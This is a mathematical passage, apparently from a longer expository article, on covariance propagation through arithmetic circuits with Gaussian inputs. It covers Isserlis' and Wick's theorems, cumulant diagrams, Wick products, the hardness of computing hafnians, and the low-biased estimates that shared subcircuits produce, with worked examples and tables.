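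The corresponding result in signal processing is the Bussgang decomposition, which splits the output of a nonlinear device with Gaussian input into a scaled copy of the input and a distortion uncorrelated with the input. *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* (Demir and Björnson, 2020) shows that the scaling factor is the average derivative of the device's function. The product rule has the same form because the derivative of $XY$ with respect to $X$ is $Y$, and the average of $Y$ is the coefficient of $\tilde X$.

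Demir and Björnson warn that the input determines the distortion, so the two are not independent. Distortions in different outputs are usually correlated too. Two nearly identical signals that go through identical hardware will have nearly identical distortions. In a simulated receiver with four antennas and coarse digitization, most of the correlations were non-zero, and some were rather large. With fine digitization, the correlations almost vanished.

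Covariance propagation gives every product gate its own independent noise, so it misses such correlations. For the two gates that both compute $z_1z_2$, it estimates a covariance of 0 instead of 1. The error has a simple form when $X$, $Y$, $U$ and $V$ are jointly Gaussian. The exact covariance of $XY$ and $UV$, as given by Bohrnstedt and Goldberger, is then

$$\begin{aligned}&\mathbb{E}[X]\mathbb{E}[U]\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,V)+\mathbb{E}[X]\mathbb{E}[V]\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,U)\\&+\mathbb{E}[Y]\mathbb{E}[U]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,V)+\mathbb{E}[Y]\mathbb{E}[V]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,U)\\&+\mathrm{Cov}(X,U)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,V)+\mathrm{Cov}(X,V)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,U).\end{aligned}$$

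Applying the product rule one gate at a time gives only the first four terms. The last two are lost because the algorithm replaces $XY$ with a linear function plus noise before it reaches $UV$.

One can keep those terms by computing all the products in a layer from the same Gaussian variables before making any replacement. Goulet and colleagues give the full formula. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) considers the same choice for a network's activation functions, which one can process a layer or a neuron at a time. He expects processing a whole layer to be more accurate because the Gaussian approximation gets worse with every nonlinear step.

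The difference is small in wide random networks. Wu and colleagues note that the covariance of two different neurons is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, so a product of two such covariances is of order $1/n$. They conclude that computing the covariances between neurons exactly would barely change the mean squared error. In an arbitrary circuit, the covariances may not be small.

### Why the covariance table stays consistent

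A covariance table must give every weighted sum of the wires a nonnegative variance. If wire $x_k$ has weight $w_k$, that variance is $\sum_{j,k}w_jw_ks_{jk}$. A table for which this sum is nonnegative for every choice of weights is called positive semidefinite.

In the full table, no weighted sum of wires has a negative variance, because the table holds the covariances of actual random variables. These variables are the wires of the linear-plus-noise circuit with Gaussian noise, where each wire is a constant plus a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables. Covariance propagation computes their means and covariances exactly. This argument requires each noise term to have a non-negative variance, which holds because $\mathrm{Var}(X)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)^2$ is non-negative whenever the variances already in the table are.

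The algorithm therefore never gives a negative mean for a gate that squares a wire, since its estimate is $\hat\mu_a^2+s_{aa}$. But a consistent table can still produce impossible estimates. The circuit that computes $z^4$ twice has a consistent table, yet the algorithm gives a mean of $-2$ for an output that is always 0. The two versions of $z^4$ are equal in the original circuit but are different random variables in the linear-plus-noise circuit.

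Gabriel Wu describes each step of the method as calculating the exact effect of an operation on Gaussian variables, then replacing the resulting distribution with the nearest Gaussian. The nearest Gaussian under Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is the one with the same means and covariances. Wu compares the method to assumed density filtering, which makes the same replacement after each new measurement. He says that methods that track cumulants above order two have no such nice interpretation.

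### The example circuit, continued

Take the two factors from the earlier example, $x=z_1+z_2$ and $y=1+z_2$. They have means 0 and 1, variances 2 and 1, and covariance 1. The product rules give

$$\mathbb{E}[xy]=0\cdot1+1=1,\qquad\mathrm{Var}(xy)=0+2+0+2\cdot1+1^2=5.$$

The computed mean and variance of $xy$ are exact because $x$ and $y$ are jointly Gaussian, even though $xy$ itself is not Gaussian. *Partitioned Update Kalman Filter* (2015) notes that the second-order extended Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking moving systems, likewise computes the correct mean and covariance of a measurement that is a quadratic function of Gaussian variables.

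Now multiply by $y$ again. This requires the covariance of $xy$ with $y$, which is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(xy,y)=\mathbb{E}[y]\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)+\mathbb{E}[x]\,\mathrm{Var}(y)=1+0=1.$$

So the mean of $xy^2$ is $1\cdot1+1=2$, which is exact too. Covariance propagation gives the exact mean for every wire of formal degree three or less. Wires of degree one are jointly Gaussian, so their covariances with wires of degree two are exact, and the mean of a degree-three product depends only on the means of its two factors and their covariance.

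However, the rule underestimates the variance of $xy^2$, giving 14 instead of 40. The factor $xy$ is not Gaussian, and the terms that the rule omits add up to 26.

The mean goes wrong at the next gate. For $xy^3$, the algorithm needs the covariance of $xy^2$ with $y$. It estimates this as $\mathbb{E}[y]\,\mathrm{Cov}(xy,y)+\mathbb{E}[xy]\,\mathrm{Var}(y)=1+1=2$, and so puts the mean of $xy^3$ at $2\cdot1+2=4$. The true mean is 6. The missing 2 is the third-order cumulant $\kappa(xy,y,y)$, which the exact covariance rule would have included. To check this, write

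$$xy-1=z_1+z_2+z_1z_2+(z_2^2-1),$$

multiply by $(y-1)^2=z_2^2$ and average. The first three terms average to zero, and the last gives $\mathbb{E}[z_2^4]-\mathbb{E}[z_2^2]=3-1=2$.

In the linear-plus-noise reading, the algorithm lost this cumulant at the gate for $xy$, where it replaced the product by $1+z_1+z_2+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ a noise term of variance 3. This noise stands for $z_1z_2+z_2^2-1$, which has the same variance but, unlike $\varepsilon$, tends to be large when $y$ is far from its mean. Rearranging the circuit as $(xy)\cdot(y\cdot y)$ still gives an estimate of 4. An algorithm that also tracks third-order cumulants recovers the missing 2.

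Further multiplications by $y$ make the error much larger:

| Product | True mean | Mean propagation | Covariance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $xy^2$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $xy^3$ | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| $xy^4$ | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| $xy^5$ | 50 | 0 | 16 |
| $xy^{10}$ | 26,200 | 0 | 512 |

At each gate, the new mean is the old mean plus the old covariance with $y$, and the rule for the new covariance gives the same sum. Both start at 1, so the estimated mean doubles at each gate, while the true mean more than doubles at every gate after $xy^2$. For $xy^{10}$, the estimate from covariance propagation is about 50 times too low, though still closer than mean propagation's estimate of 0.

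## Isserlis' and Wick's rules for products of many factors

Covariance propagation gives a mean of 512 for $xy^{10}$, but the true mean is 26,200. Since $x$ and $y$ are jointly Gaussian, their means and covariances determine the true mean, and a formula Leon Isserlis published in 1918 gives it directly. The formula is a sum of many terms, and covariance propagation computes only some of them.

### Isserlis' theorem

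Let $X_1,\dots,X_{2n}$ be jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero. A pairing is a way of dividing these $2n$ factors into $n$ pairs. By Isserlis' theorem, the mean of the product is a sum over all pairings $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2\cdots X_{2n}]=\sum_{P}\;\prod_{\{i,j\}\in P}\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j).$$

If the number of factors is odd, the mean is zero. Four factors have three pairings, so

$$\mathbb{E}[ABCD]=\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,D)+\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)\,\mathrm{Cov}(B,D)+\mathrm{Cov}(A,D)\,\mathrm{Cov}(B,C).$$

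The same variable may appear several times. If all four factors are $z$, each of the three pairings contributes 1, so $\mathbb{E}[z^4]=3$. For $(z_1+z_2)^2z_2^2$, the pairings contribute 2, 1 and 1, so the mean is 4.

The first of the $2n$ factors has $2n-1$ possible partners, the next unpaired factor has $2n-3$, and so on. The number of pairings is therefore $1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2n-1)$, written $(2n-1)!!$, which is 3 for four factors, 15 for six and 105 for eight.

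The proof compares two expansions of the same function. For jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t_1X_1+\dots+t_{2n}X_{2n}}\right]=\exp\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}t_it_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)\Big).$$

Consider the coefficient of $t_1t_2\cdots t_{2n}$, where each parameter appears exactly once. On the left, it is $\mathbb{E}[X_1\cdots X_{2n}]$. On the right, it can only come from this term of the exponential series:

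$$\frac1{n!}\Big(\sum_{i<j}t_it_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)+\tfrac12\sum_i t_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i)\Big)^{n}.$$

The terms with $t_i^2$ cannot contribute, so each of the $n$ copies of the bracket must supply one pair, and together the pairs must cover every factor once. Each pairing arises in $n!$ orders, which cancels the $1/n!$ in front. The right side has no terms of odd degree, so an odd number of factors gives zero.

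Physicists call the same rule Wick's theorem, after Gian-Carlo Wick, who published his version in 1950. Wu and colleagues note that it also follows directly from the partition formula. First-order cumulants are zero here because the means are zero, and Gaussian cumulants above order two are always zero, so only partitions into pairs contribute to the sum.

### Non-zero means and non-Gaussian factors

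If the factors have non-zero means, each can be written as its mean plus its deviation. Multiplying out and taking the expectation gives a sum over every way of dividing the factors into pairs and singles, where each pair contributes a covariance and each single contributes a mean. Four factors allow ten such divisions: three with two pairs, six with one pair and two singles, and one with four singles.

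This gives the true means in the previous section's table, where $x$ has mean 0, $y$ has mean 1, and $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ are both 1. In $xy^3$, the factor $x$ must be paired, because an unpaired $x$ contributes its mean of 0. It has three possible partners, and the two remaining copies of $y$ can form a pair or stay unpaired. Each of these six divisions contributes 1, so the mean is 6. In $xy^{10}$, $x$ has ten possible partners, and the other nine factors can be divided into pairs and singles in 2,620 ways, so the mean is 26,200.

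For non-Gaussian variables, the full partition formula applies, and blocks of three or more factors contribute their joint cumulants. The formula has 15 terms for four factors and 4,140 for eight.

### The pairings that covariance propagation keeps

Suppose a circuit multiplies jointly Gaussian factors $X_1,X_2,X_3,\dots$ one after another. After each gate, covariance propagation keeps the mean and linear part of the partial product and replaces the rest with independent noise. A factor is "waiting" if its partner has not yet entered the product. Terms with one waiting factor make up the linear part. The algorithm replaces terms with two or more waiting factors with noise, so they cannot contribute to any later mean. It therefore keeps exactly those divisions into pairs in which at most one factor is waiting at any time.

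Take four factors with mean zero. If $X_1$ pairs with $X_2$, nothing is waiting after the first gate, and $X_3$ can then pair with $X_4$. In the other two pairings, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both waiting after the first gate, and the algorithm loses the term. For $2n$ factors with mean zero, its estimate is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_3,X_4)\cdots\mathrm{Cov}(X_{2n-1},X_{2n}),$$

which is one pairing out of $(2n-1)!!$. If all the covariances are equal, the estimate is too small by a factor of 3 for four factors, 15 for six and 105 for eight. For example, multiplying by $z$ repeatedly until the circuit reaches $z^8$ gives an estimated mean of 1 instead of 105.

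Multiplying in a different order keeps a different pairing, but still only one, as long as the circuit uses each intermediate product only once. The estimate can therefore depend on the order even though the output does not. For four mean-zero variables with $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)=\mathrm{Cov}(C,D)=1$, Christiano and colleagues consider these covariances a strong reason to expect a non-zero mean for $ABCD$, and find it unsatisfying to ignore them. If the other covariances are zero, the true mean is 1. Covariance propagation returns 1 for the order $A,B,C,D$, but 0 for the order $A,C,B,D$.

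The missing pairings can also make the estimate too high. Consider

$$z_1\cdot z_1\cdot(2z_2+z_1)\cdot(2z_2-z_1).$$

The last two factors have covariance $4-1=3$, so the algorithm gives $1\cdot3=3$. The other two pairings each contribute $1\cdot(-1)=-1$, so the true mean is $3-1-1=1$.

When the factors have non-zero means, the algorithm keeps more terms, because factors that enter while another is waiting to be paired can contribute their means. Each division it keeps comes from cutting the row of $N$ factors into consecutive runs, pairing the two ends of every run of length two or more, and leaving all other factors single. There are $2^{N-1}$ ways to cut the row.

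| Factors | All pairings | Kept if means are zero | All divisions into pairs and singles | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 76 | 32 |
| 8 | 105 | 1 | 764 | 128 |
| 10 | 945 | 1 | 9,496 | 512 |

These counts alone do not measure the error, because the terms can differ greatly in size. For $(10+z)^4$, computed one factor at a time, the ten terms add up to $10{,}000+600+3=10{,}603$. The algorithm drops two terms that contribute 1 each, so its estimate of 10,601 is almost exact.

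### Cumulants of products

The covariance and variance rules for a product gate are special cases of a formula for the joint cumulant of several products, which Leonov and Shiryaev published in 1959. Put the factors of the first product in a group $G_1$, those of the second in $G_2$, and so on. Then

$$\kappa\Big(\prod_{i\in G_1}X_i,\;\dots,\;\prod_{i\in G_r}X_i\Big)=\sum_{\pi\text{ connects the groups}}\;\prod_{B\in\pi}\kappa(X_i:i\in B).$$

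The sum runs over partitions $\pi$ of all the factors together. A partition connects the groups if one can get from any group to any other by moving between groups that have factors in the same block.

Wu and colleagues represent each partition by a diagram with a dot for each factor, a circle around each group and a link for each block. The formula includes only connected diagrams. Physicists use similar diagrams in statistical mechanics, with links that each join two dots. Wu and colleagues also use links that join three or more dots to represent the higher cumulants.

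Their proof is for powers of variables, but it works equally well for any products. It expands the mean of the product of all the factors in two ways:

- **Factor by factor.** The partition formula gives a sum over all partitions of the factors. Each partition gathers the groups into clusters, and it connects the groups within each cluster. The mean is thus a sum over all possible clusterings, in which each cluster contributes its own sum over connecting partitions.
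- **Group by group.** If each group's product counts as one variable, the partition formula again gives a sum over all clusterings. Here each cluster contributes the joint cumulant of its products.

The partition formula determines cumulants uniquely, so the two contributions of each cluster must be equal.

For the covariance of $XY$ with $W$, the groups are $\{X,Y\}$ and $\{W\}$. Three of the five partitions of $\{X,Y,W\}$ connect the groups by putting $W$ in a block with $X$, with $Y$ or with both. These partitions give the three terms of the exact covariance rule.

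For the variance of $XY$, the groups are $\{X,Y\}$ and a second copy, $\{X',Y'\}$. Four of the 15 partitions of these four factors leave the groups unconnected. The other eleven are listed below, with slashes between blocks.

| Diagrams | Total contribution |
|---|---|
| $XX'/Y/Y'$, $\;YY'/X/X'$, $\;XY'/Y/X'$, $\;YX'/X/Y'$ | $\mathbb{E}[Y]^2\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathbb{E}[X]^2\mathrm{Var}(Y)+2\,\mathbb{E}[X]\mathbb{E}[Y]\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$ |
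| $XX'/YY'$, $\;XY'/YX'$ | $\mathrm{Var}(X)\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)^2$ |
| $XYY'/X'$, $\;YX'Y'/X$, $\;XYX'/Y'$, $\;XX'Y'/Y$ | $2\,\mathbb{E}[X]\,\kappa(X,Y,Y)+2\,\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\kappa(X,X,Y)$ |
| $XYX'Y'$ | $\kappa(X,X,Y,Y)$ |

Together they make up the exact variance formula from the previous section.

The formula also gives the higher cumulants that a product gate creates from Gaussian factors. For the third cumulant of $z^2$, take three groups of two copies of $z$ each. Of the 15 pairings of these six factors, one pairs the two copies within each group, and six connect only two of the groups. The remaining eight connect all three, so $\kappa(z^2,z^2,z^2)=8$. The order-$r$ cumulant of $z^2$ is $2^{r-1}(r-1)!$, so a single squaring gate produces non-zero cumulants at every order. Christiano and colleagues have a recursive algorithm that propagates some of these cumulants.

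### Wick products

The terms that covariance propagation turns into noise have a precise description. The Wick product of several variables, written with colons as ${:}X_1\cdots X_n{:}$, is their ordinary product with its lower-order parts subtracted. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, define it through the identity

$$X_1\cdots X_n=\sum_{S}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i\notin S}X_i\Big]\;{:}\prod_{i\in S}X_i{:}$$

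where $S$ runs over all subsets of the factors and the Wick product of no factors is 1. The subset containing every factor gives the only Wick product of order $n$, so the identity defines these products one order at a time. For one variable, ${:}X{:}=X-\mathbb{E}[X]=\tilde X$. For two,

$${:}XY{:}=\tilde X\tilde Y-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

and the ordinary product splits into its mean, a linear part and a Wick product:

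$$XY=\mathbb{E}[XY]+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\tilde X+\mathbb{E}[X]\,\tilde Y\big)+{:}XY{:}.$$

The last part becomes noise. In a longer product of jointly Gaussian factors, the Wick products of two or more factors contain the terms in which two or more factors remain unpaired.

Every Wick product of one or more variables has mean zero. This is clear for a single variable. For $n$ variables, we assume the result for fewer variables and take the mean of both sides of the identity. The left side becomes $\mathbb{E}[X_1\cdots X_n]$. On the right, the empty subset contributes the same quantity and the smaller non-empty subsets contribute zero, so the remaining Wick product must also have mean zero. MacLeod and colleagues also prove that the derivative of a Wick product with respect to one of its factors is the Wick product of the others. For ${:}XY{:}$, the derivative with respect to $X$ is $\tilde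 Y$.

The Wick powers of a standard normal $z$ are the Hermite polynomials, such as $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. Wick products make covariances of Gaussian products easier to compute, because pairs of factors within the same Wick product contribute nothing. For two Wick products of jointly Gaussian variables, each one-to-one matching of the factors of the first with the factors of the second contributes the product of the matched pairs' covariances, and the covariance is the sum of these contributions. If the two have different numbers of factors, the covariance is zero.

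As an example, let $X$ and $Y$ be standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Since $X^3={:}X^3{:}+3X$, and likewise for $Y$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X^3,Y^3)=9\rho+6\rho^3.$$

The nine comes from the linear parts, $3X$ and $3Y$, and the six from the ways of matching three factors with three. Counting pairings gives the same result, since nine of the 15 pairings have one pair that joins the two groups and six have three. If the circuit computes each cube by two successive multiplications, covariance propagation keeps one of the nine pairings and none of the six, so its estimate is $\rho$.

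Wu and colleagues lose fewer terms in neural networks because they apply a neuron's whole activation function $\phi$ in one step. For jointly Gaussian $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(X),\phi(Y)\big)=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac1{k!}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi^{(k)}(X)]\;\mathbb{E}[\phi^{(k)}(Y)]\;\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)^k,$$

where $\phi^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative. The $k$-th term collects the diagrams with $k$ links between the two groups. For two different neurons, their version of covariance propagation keeps only $k=1$. With $\phi(x)=x^3$, that would be $9\rho$, which is close to the true covariance when $\rho$ is small.

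### From averages to single inputs

MacLeod and colleagues, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, present cumulants as a way to explain averages and Wick products as a way to explain individual values. The small circuit $(z_1+z_2)(z_2+1)$ has the value 9 at $z_1=1$, $z_2=2$, where both factors equal 3. The factors have means 0 and 1 and covariance 1, so their deviations are 3 and 2. The decomposition of the output is then

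$$9=\underbrace{1}_{\text{mean}}+\underbrace{1\cdot3+0\cdot2}_{\text{linear part}}+\underbrace{3\cdot2-1}_{\text{Wick product}}.$$

More than half of this output comes from the joint effect of the two deviations. That part averages to zero because the correction to the mean already includes the covariance.

A tentative proposal called Wick propagation uses this decomposition at every product gate, in an algorithm that tracks only some covariances. Let $p_{ab}$ be 1 if the algorithm tracks the covariance of wires $x_a$ and $x_b$, and 0 if it does not. For the gate $x_c=x_ax_b$, the estimated mean is $\hat\mu_c=\hat\mu_a\hat\mu_b+p_{ab}s_{ab}$. The estimate for a single input is

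$$\hat x_c=\hat\mu_c+\hat\mu_b(x_a-\hat\mu_a)+\hat\mu_a(x_b-\hat\mu_b)+p_{ab}\,{:}x_ax_b{:}.$$

If $p_{ab}=1$, the terms add up to the actual product. If $p_{ab}=0$, the gate becomes linear. In the example above, the estimate would be 9 with the covariance and $0+3=3$ without it.

The intended use is detecting unusual behaviour in neural networks. One would look for a set of covariances that accounts for a network's typical performance, then use the same set to estimate its performance on a new input. A poor estimate would suggest that the network had reached its output in an unusual way. The proposal comes with a caution that its details may be wrong.

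MacLeod and colleagues extend both decompositions from products to arbitrary functions $f(x,y)$. Their generalized covariance is the average of $f$ when $X$ and $Y$ come from the same draw, minus the average when they come from separate draws. It equals the ordinary covariance when $f(x,y)=xy$, but lacks some familiar properties in general. For example, doubling $X$ need not double the generalized covariance. MacLeod and colleagues suggest using the corresponding Wick terms to measure how much a particular combination of inputs contributed to a network's output.

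### The cost of adding up every pairing

Even when the covariances are known, Isserlis' formula is hard to use directly on products of many factors because it sums over so many pairings. This sum is the hafnian of the covariance matrix. For a matrix of zeros and ones that records which points of a network are linked, the hafnian counts the perfect matchings, which are the ways to choose links so that every point belongs to exactly one chosen link.

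Computing the hafnian is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This follows from the circuit in the first section whose mean is a permanent. The circuit multiplies $2n$ Gaussian factors ($n$ inputs and $n$ weighted sums of them), so by Isserlis' theorem its mean is also a hafnian. Any method for computing hafnians can therefore be used to compute permanents. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-hard even when every entry is 0 or 1.

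The best exact algorithms are much faster than listing the pairings, but still exponential. *A faster hafnian formula for complex matrices* (Björklund, Gupt and Quesada, 2018) gives an algorithm whose running time for $2n$ factors grows as $n^32^n$. It first fixes an arbitrary pairing of the rows. For each of the $2^n$ subsets of those pairs, it uses the eigenvalues of the corresponding submatrix to sum closed walks that alternate between matrix entries and fixed pairs. Adding the results with alternating signs cancels every collection of walks that misses a fixed pair and leaves one term for each pairing of the factors.

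On a random matrix with 54 rows, the program took about 1,600 seconds with 16 parallel threads. Listing all the pairings would have meant listing about $1.6\times10^{35}$. Rounding errors made the result wrong by about 50% for a 54-row matrix with every entry equal to 1. Björklund and colleagues estimated that a matrix with 100 rows would occupy all 288,000 processors of the Titan supercomputer for about a month and a half.

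They thought a substantially better exponent was unlikely because it would also give a faster algorithm for the permanent than any known. *Using Gaussian Boson Samplers to Approximate Gaussian Expectation Problems* (2025) still cites their running time as the best available. Running time still grew exponentially in *Rapid Gaussian Boson Sampling Circuit Screening for GKP States Creation* (2026), which uses hafnians to simulate quantum-optical circuits. One evaluation for a circuit with five channels of light took about five minutes on a workstation.

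The exact calculation is much easier when many factors depend on few inputs, so the hard cases have many inputs as well as many factors. Björklund and colleagues describe a method for matrices of low rank that expands the product into monomials and averages each one, as in the exact method from the first section. If 100 factors are linear functions of the same three inputs, this method averages only 5,151 monomials, compared with about $2.7\times10^{78}$ pairings.

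Approximation does not generally avoid the problem. When covariances have both signs, large groups of pairings can nearly cancel, so a small relative error requires computing the cancellation accurately. It is #P-hard to approximate even the squared magnitude of a hafnian within a constant factor, by a result in *The computational complexity of bosonic Lindbladian fixed points* (2026).

Less is known when no covariance is negative. In *Approximating permanents and hafnians* (2016), Alexander Barvinok gave an algorithm that approximates the hafnian of certain matrices with positive entries to any chosen relative error in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. He knew of no polynomial-time method that does this for non-negative matrices in general. *Using Gaussian Boson Samplers to Approximate Gaussian Expectation Problems* leaves open whether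 that approximation problem is #P-hard.

Squares of products lead to a closely related sum. For two mean-zero Gaussian variables,

$$\mathbb{E}[(X_1X_2)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(X_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_2)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)^2,$$

which is the permanent of their covariance matrix except for the 2. With more variables, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the sum still has the same terms as the permanent, each multiplied by a power of two. They knew of no efficient way to compute the permanent even for covariance matrices, and the best approximation they cite has an exponential error. The mean of a square cannot be negative, but adding up only some of the terms can give a negative number, which becomes a problem for algorithms that work from incomplete covariances.

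## Why shared subcircuits bias low-order estimates

Adding up every pairing takes too long for most circuits, so practical algorithms keep only low-order terms. Their error depends on the wiring. If the factors of a product have no inputs in common, they are independent, and mean propagation adds no new error at that gate. Errors arise at shared subcircuits, where both factors depend on the same earlier wire.

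These errors often have the same sign, which makes them worse than random ones. When a circuit adds ten thousand products, independent errors of $+1$ or $-1$ mostly cancel and leave a total error of around 100, but if every error is $+1$, the total error is 10,000.

### The sign of the missing covariance

Take a product $f(s)\,g(s)$ whose factors both depend on one earlier wire $s$. If mean propagation has the right mean for each factor, its error at this gate is $\mathrm{Cov}(f(s),g(s))$. Let $s'$ be an independent second draw from the distribution of $s$. Then

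$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(s),g(s))=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s)-f(s'))\,(g(s)-g(s'))\big],$$

as one can check by multiplying out the brackets.

If $f$ and $g$ are both nondecreasing in $s$, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so the covariance cannot be negative. This is Chebyshev's association inequality, and it implies that mean propagation never overestimates the mean at such a gate. If one factor is nondecreasing and the other is nonincreasing, the brackets never have the same nonzero sign, so the estimate is never too low.

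Two factors have a non-negative covariance if they put the values of $s$ in the same order, even if they don't rise everywhere. For example, $s^2$ and $s^4$ both fall until $s=0$ and rise afterwards, and their covariance is non-negative whatever the distribution of $s$.

The product $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, is a simple case with one rising and one falling factor. One of the factors is always zero, so the product is too. Mean propagation estimates its mean as $p(1-p)$, which is $1/4$ for a fair coin. Covariance propagation subtracts the variance of $s$, also $p(1-p)$, and gets the correct mean of 0. However, for a fair coin it gives the product a variance of $1/8$ instead of 0. If a later gate squares the product, the estimated mean of the square is therefore $1/8$ instead of 0.

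Factors usually share more than one input. By Harris's inequality, if the inputs are independent and neither factor ever falls when an input rises, the covariance of the factors is non-negative. The proof is by induction on the number of inputs. With the last input fixed, the result for fewer inputs implies that the average of the product over the other inputs is at least the product of the factors' averages. Those two averages depend only on the last input and never fall as it rises, so Chebyshev's inequality completes the proof.

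If no input or constant can be negative, the inequality implies that mean propagation gives a lower bound on the true mean of the circuit's output. Every wire is then non-negative and never falls when an input rises, so any error introduced at a product gate is an underestimate. Underestimates at earlier gates can only lower the estimates at later product and sum gates. Gaussian inputs can be negative, so they need a different argument, given below with the repeated squares.

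### How much the linear rule keeps

The previous section's series for the covariance of two activations also works for two different functions of one Gaussian wire. If $s$ has variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(s),g(s)\big)=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{\sigma^{2k}}{k!}\;\mathbb{E}[f^{(k)}(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[g^{(k)}(s)].$$

We derive the formula by writing each factor as a sum of Hermite polynomials in the standardized variable $(s-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $s$. The coefficient of the $k$-th polynomial in $f$ is $\sigma^k\,\mathbb{E}[f^{(k)}(s)]/k!$. Different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, and the $k$-th has variance $k!$, so multiplying matching coefficients gives the formula. The first term depends on the average slopes of the factors and the second on their average curvatures. The sum is finite because every wire is a polynomial.

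Now suppose that two separate product gates compute $f$ and $g$ from linear functions of $s$, with $f(s)=(a+bs)(c+ds)$. The covariance rule gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(s),s)=\big(b\,\mathbb{E}[c+ds]+d\,\mathbb{E}[a+bs]\big)\,\sigma^2,$$

and the bracket is the average derivative of $f$. Applying the rule again at the gate for $g$ multiplies this by the average derivative of $g$. The estimated covariance is therefore

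$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(s)]\,\mathbb{E}[g'(s)],$$

which is the first term of the series. The algorithm has replaced the rest with independent noise.

For these quadratic factors, the estimated covariance omits only the term containing the curvatures of $f$ and $g$. The estimate is too low when $f$ and $g$ curve in the same direction and too high when they curve in opposite directions. For example, suppose one gate computes $z^2$ and another computes it again for use in $1-z^2$. Covariance propagation estimates the mean of $z^2(1-z^2)$ as $1\cdot0+0=0$, but the true mean is $1-3=-2$.

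The fraction of the covariance that the linear rule misses depends on the mean of $s$. If $s$ has mean $\mu$ and variance 1, two copies of $s^2$ have covariance $4\mu^2+2$, and the linear rule keeps only $4\mu^2$. With $\mu=10$ it keeps 400 out of 402, but with $\mu=0$ it keeps none of the 2. The inputs of these circuits all have mean zero, so the fraction lost is largest in the first few layers of gates.

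In wide random networks, the covariance between two different neurons is small enough to make the later terms of the series negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink as the network gets wider, so truncating the series in that case leaves an error at any width, as Wu and colleagues point out. A wire that feeds both factors of a product is similar to a neuron paired with itself, because the wire's variance takes the place of the small covariance between two different neurons.

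Covariance propagation can also lose part of the first term when a function takes several gates to compute. For the two cubes in the previous section, it kept only $\rho$ of a first term of $9\rho$.

### Computing the same square twice

Let two separate gates compute $u=z\cdot z$ and $v=z\cdot z$. The wires always have the same value. Covariance propagation correctly gives each a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, but estimates their covariance as

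$$\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,u)+\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,u)=0.$$

The true covariance is 2. Anything that combines the two wires inherits the mistake:

| Quantity | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)$ | 0 | 2 |
| $\mathbb{E}[uv]$ | 1 | 3 |
| $\mathbb{E}[(u-v)^2]$ | 4 | 0 |
| $\mathbb{E}[u\cdot u]$ | 3 | 3 |

The last row is correct because squaring $u$ uses the variance of $u$, and the variance rule includes the second-order terms that the covariance rule leaves out.

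More copies make the discrepancy larger. Suppose a circuit computes $z^2$ at a hundred gates and averages the results. The average is still $z^2$, with variance 2. Covariance propagation treats the copies as uncorrelated, so it estimates the variance as $2/100=0.02$, as if the circuit had averaged the squares of a hundred different inputs. It then estimates the mean of the squared average as 1.02 instead of 3.

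Merging gates that apply the same operation to the same wires would fix this example, but it would miss equal wires that come from different calculations. For instance, suppose one wire computes $(z_1+z_2)^2$ and another computes $z_1^2+2z_1z_2+z_2^2$ term by term. The wires are always equal, but no two of the product gates are duplicates. Covariance propagation gives both wires the correct variance of 8, but puts their covariance at 0 instead of 8. It therefore estimates the mean square of their difference as 16 instead of 0.

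Engineers have a similar problem in interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through a calculation. Wang (2024), in *Statistical Taylor Expansion*, uses the example

$$x^2-x=x(x-1)=\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2-\tfrac14.$$

If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from $-1$ to 1 for the first form, from $-1$ to 0 for the second and from $-\tfrac14$ to 0 for the third. Only the third range is correct. The other two are too wide, an error known as the dependency problem.

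Wang avoids it by expanding the whole function in terms of its inputs before calculating a mean and variance, since equal functions have equal expansions. For an arithmetic circuit, that means multiplying everything out, which can produce too many terms.

Mean propagation evaluates the circuit with every input set to zero. Unlike covariance propagation, it therefore gives the same estimate, right or wrong, for all circuits that compute the same polynomial.

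### Repeated squaring

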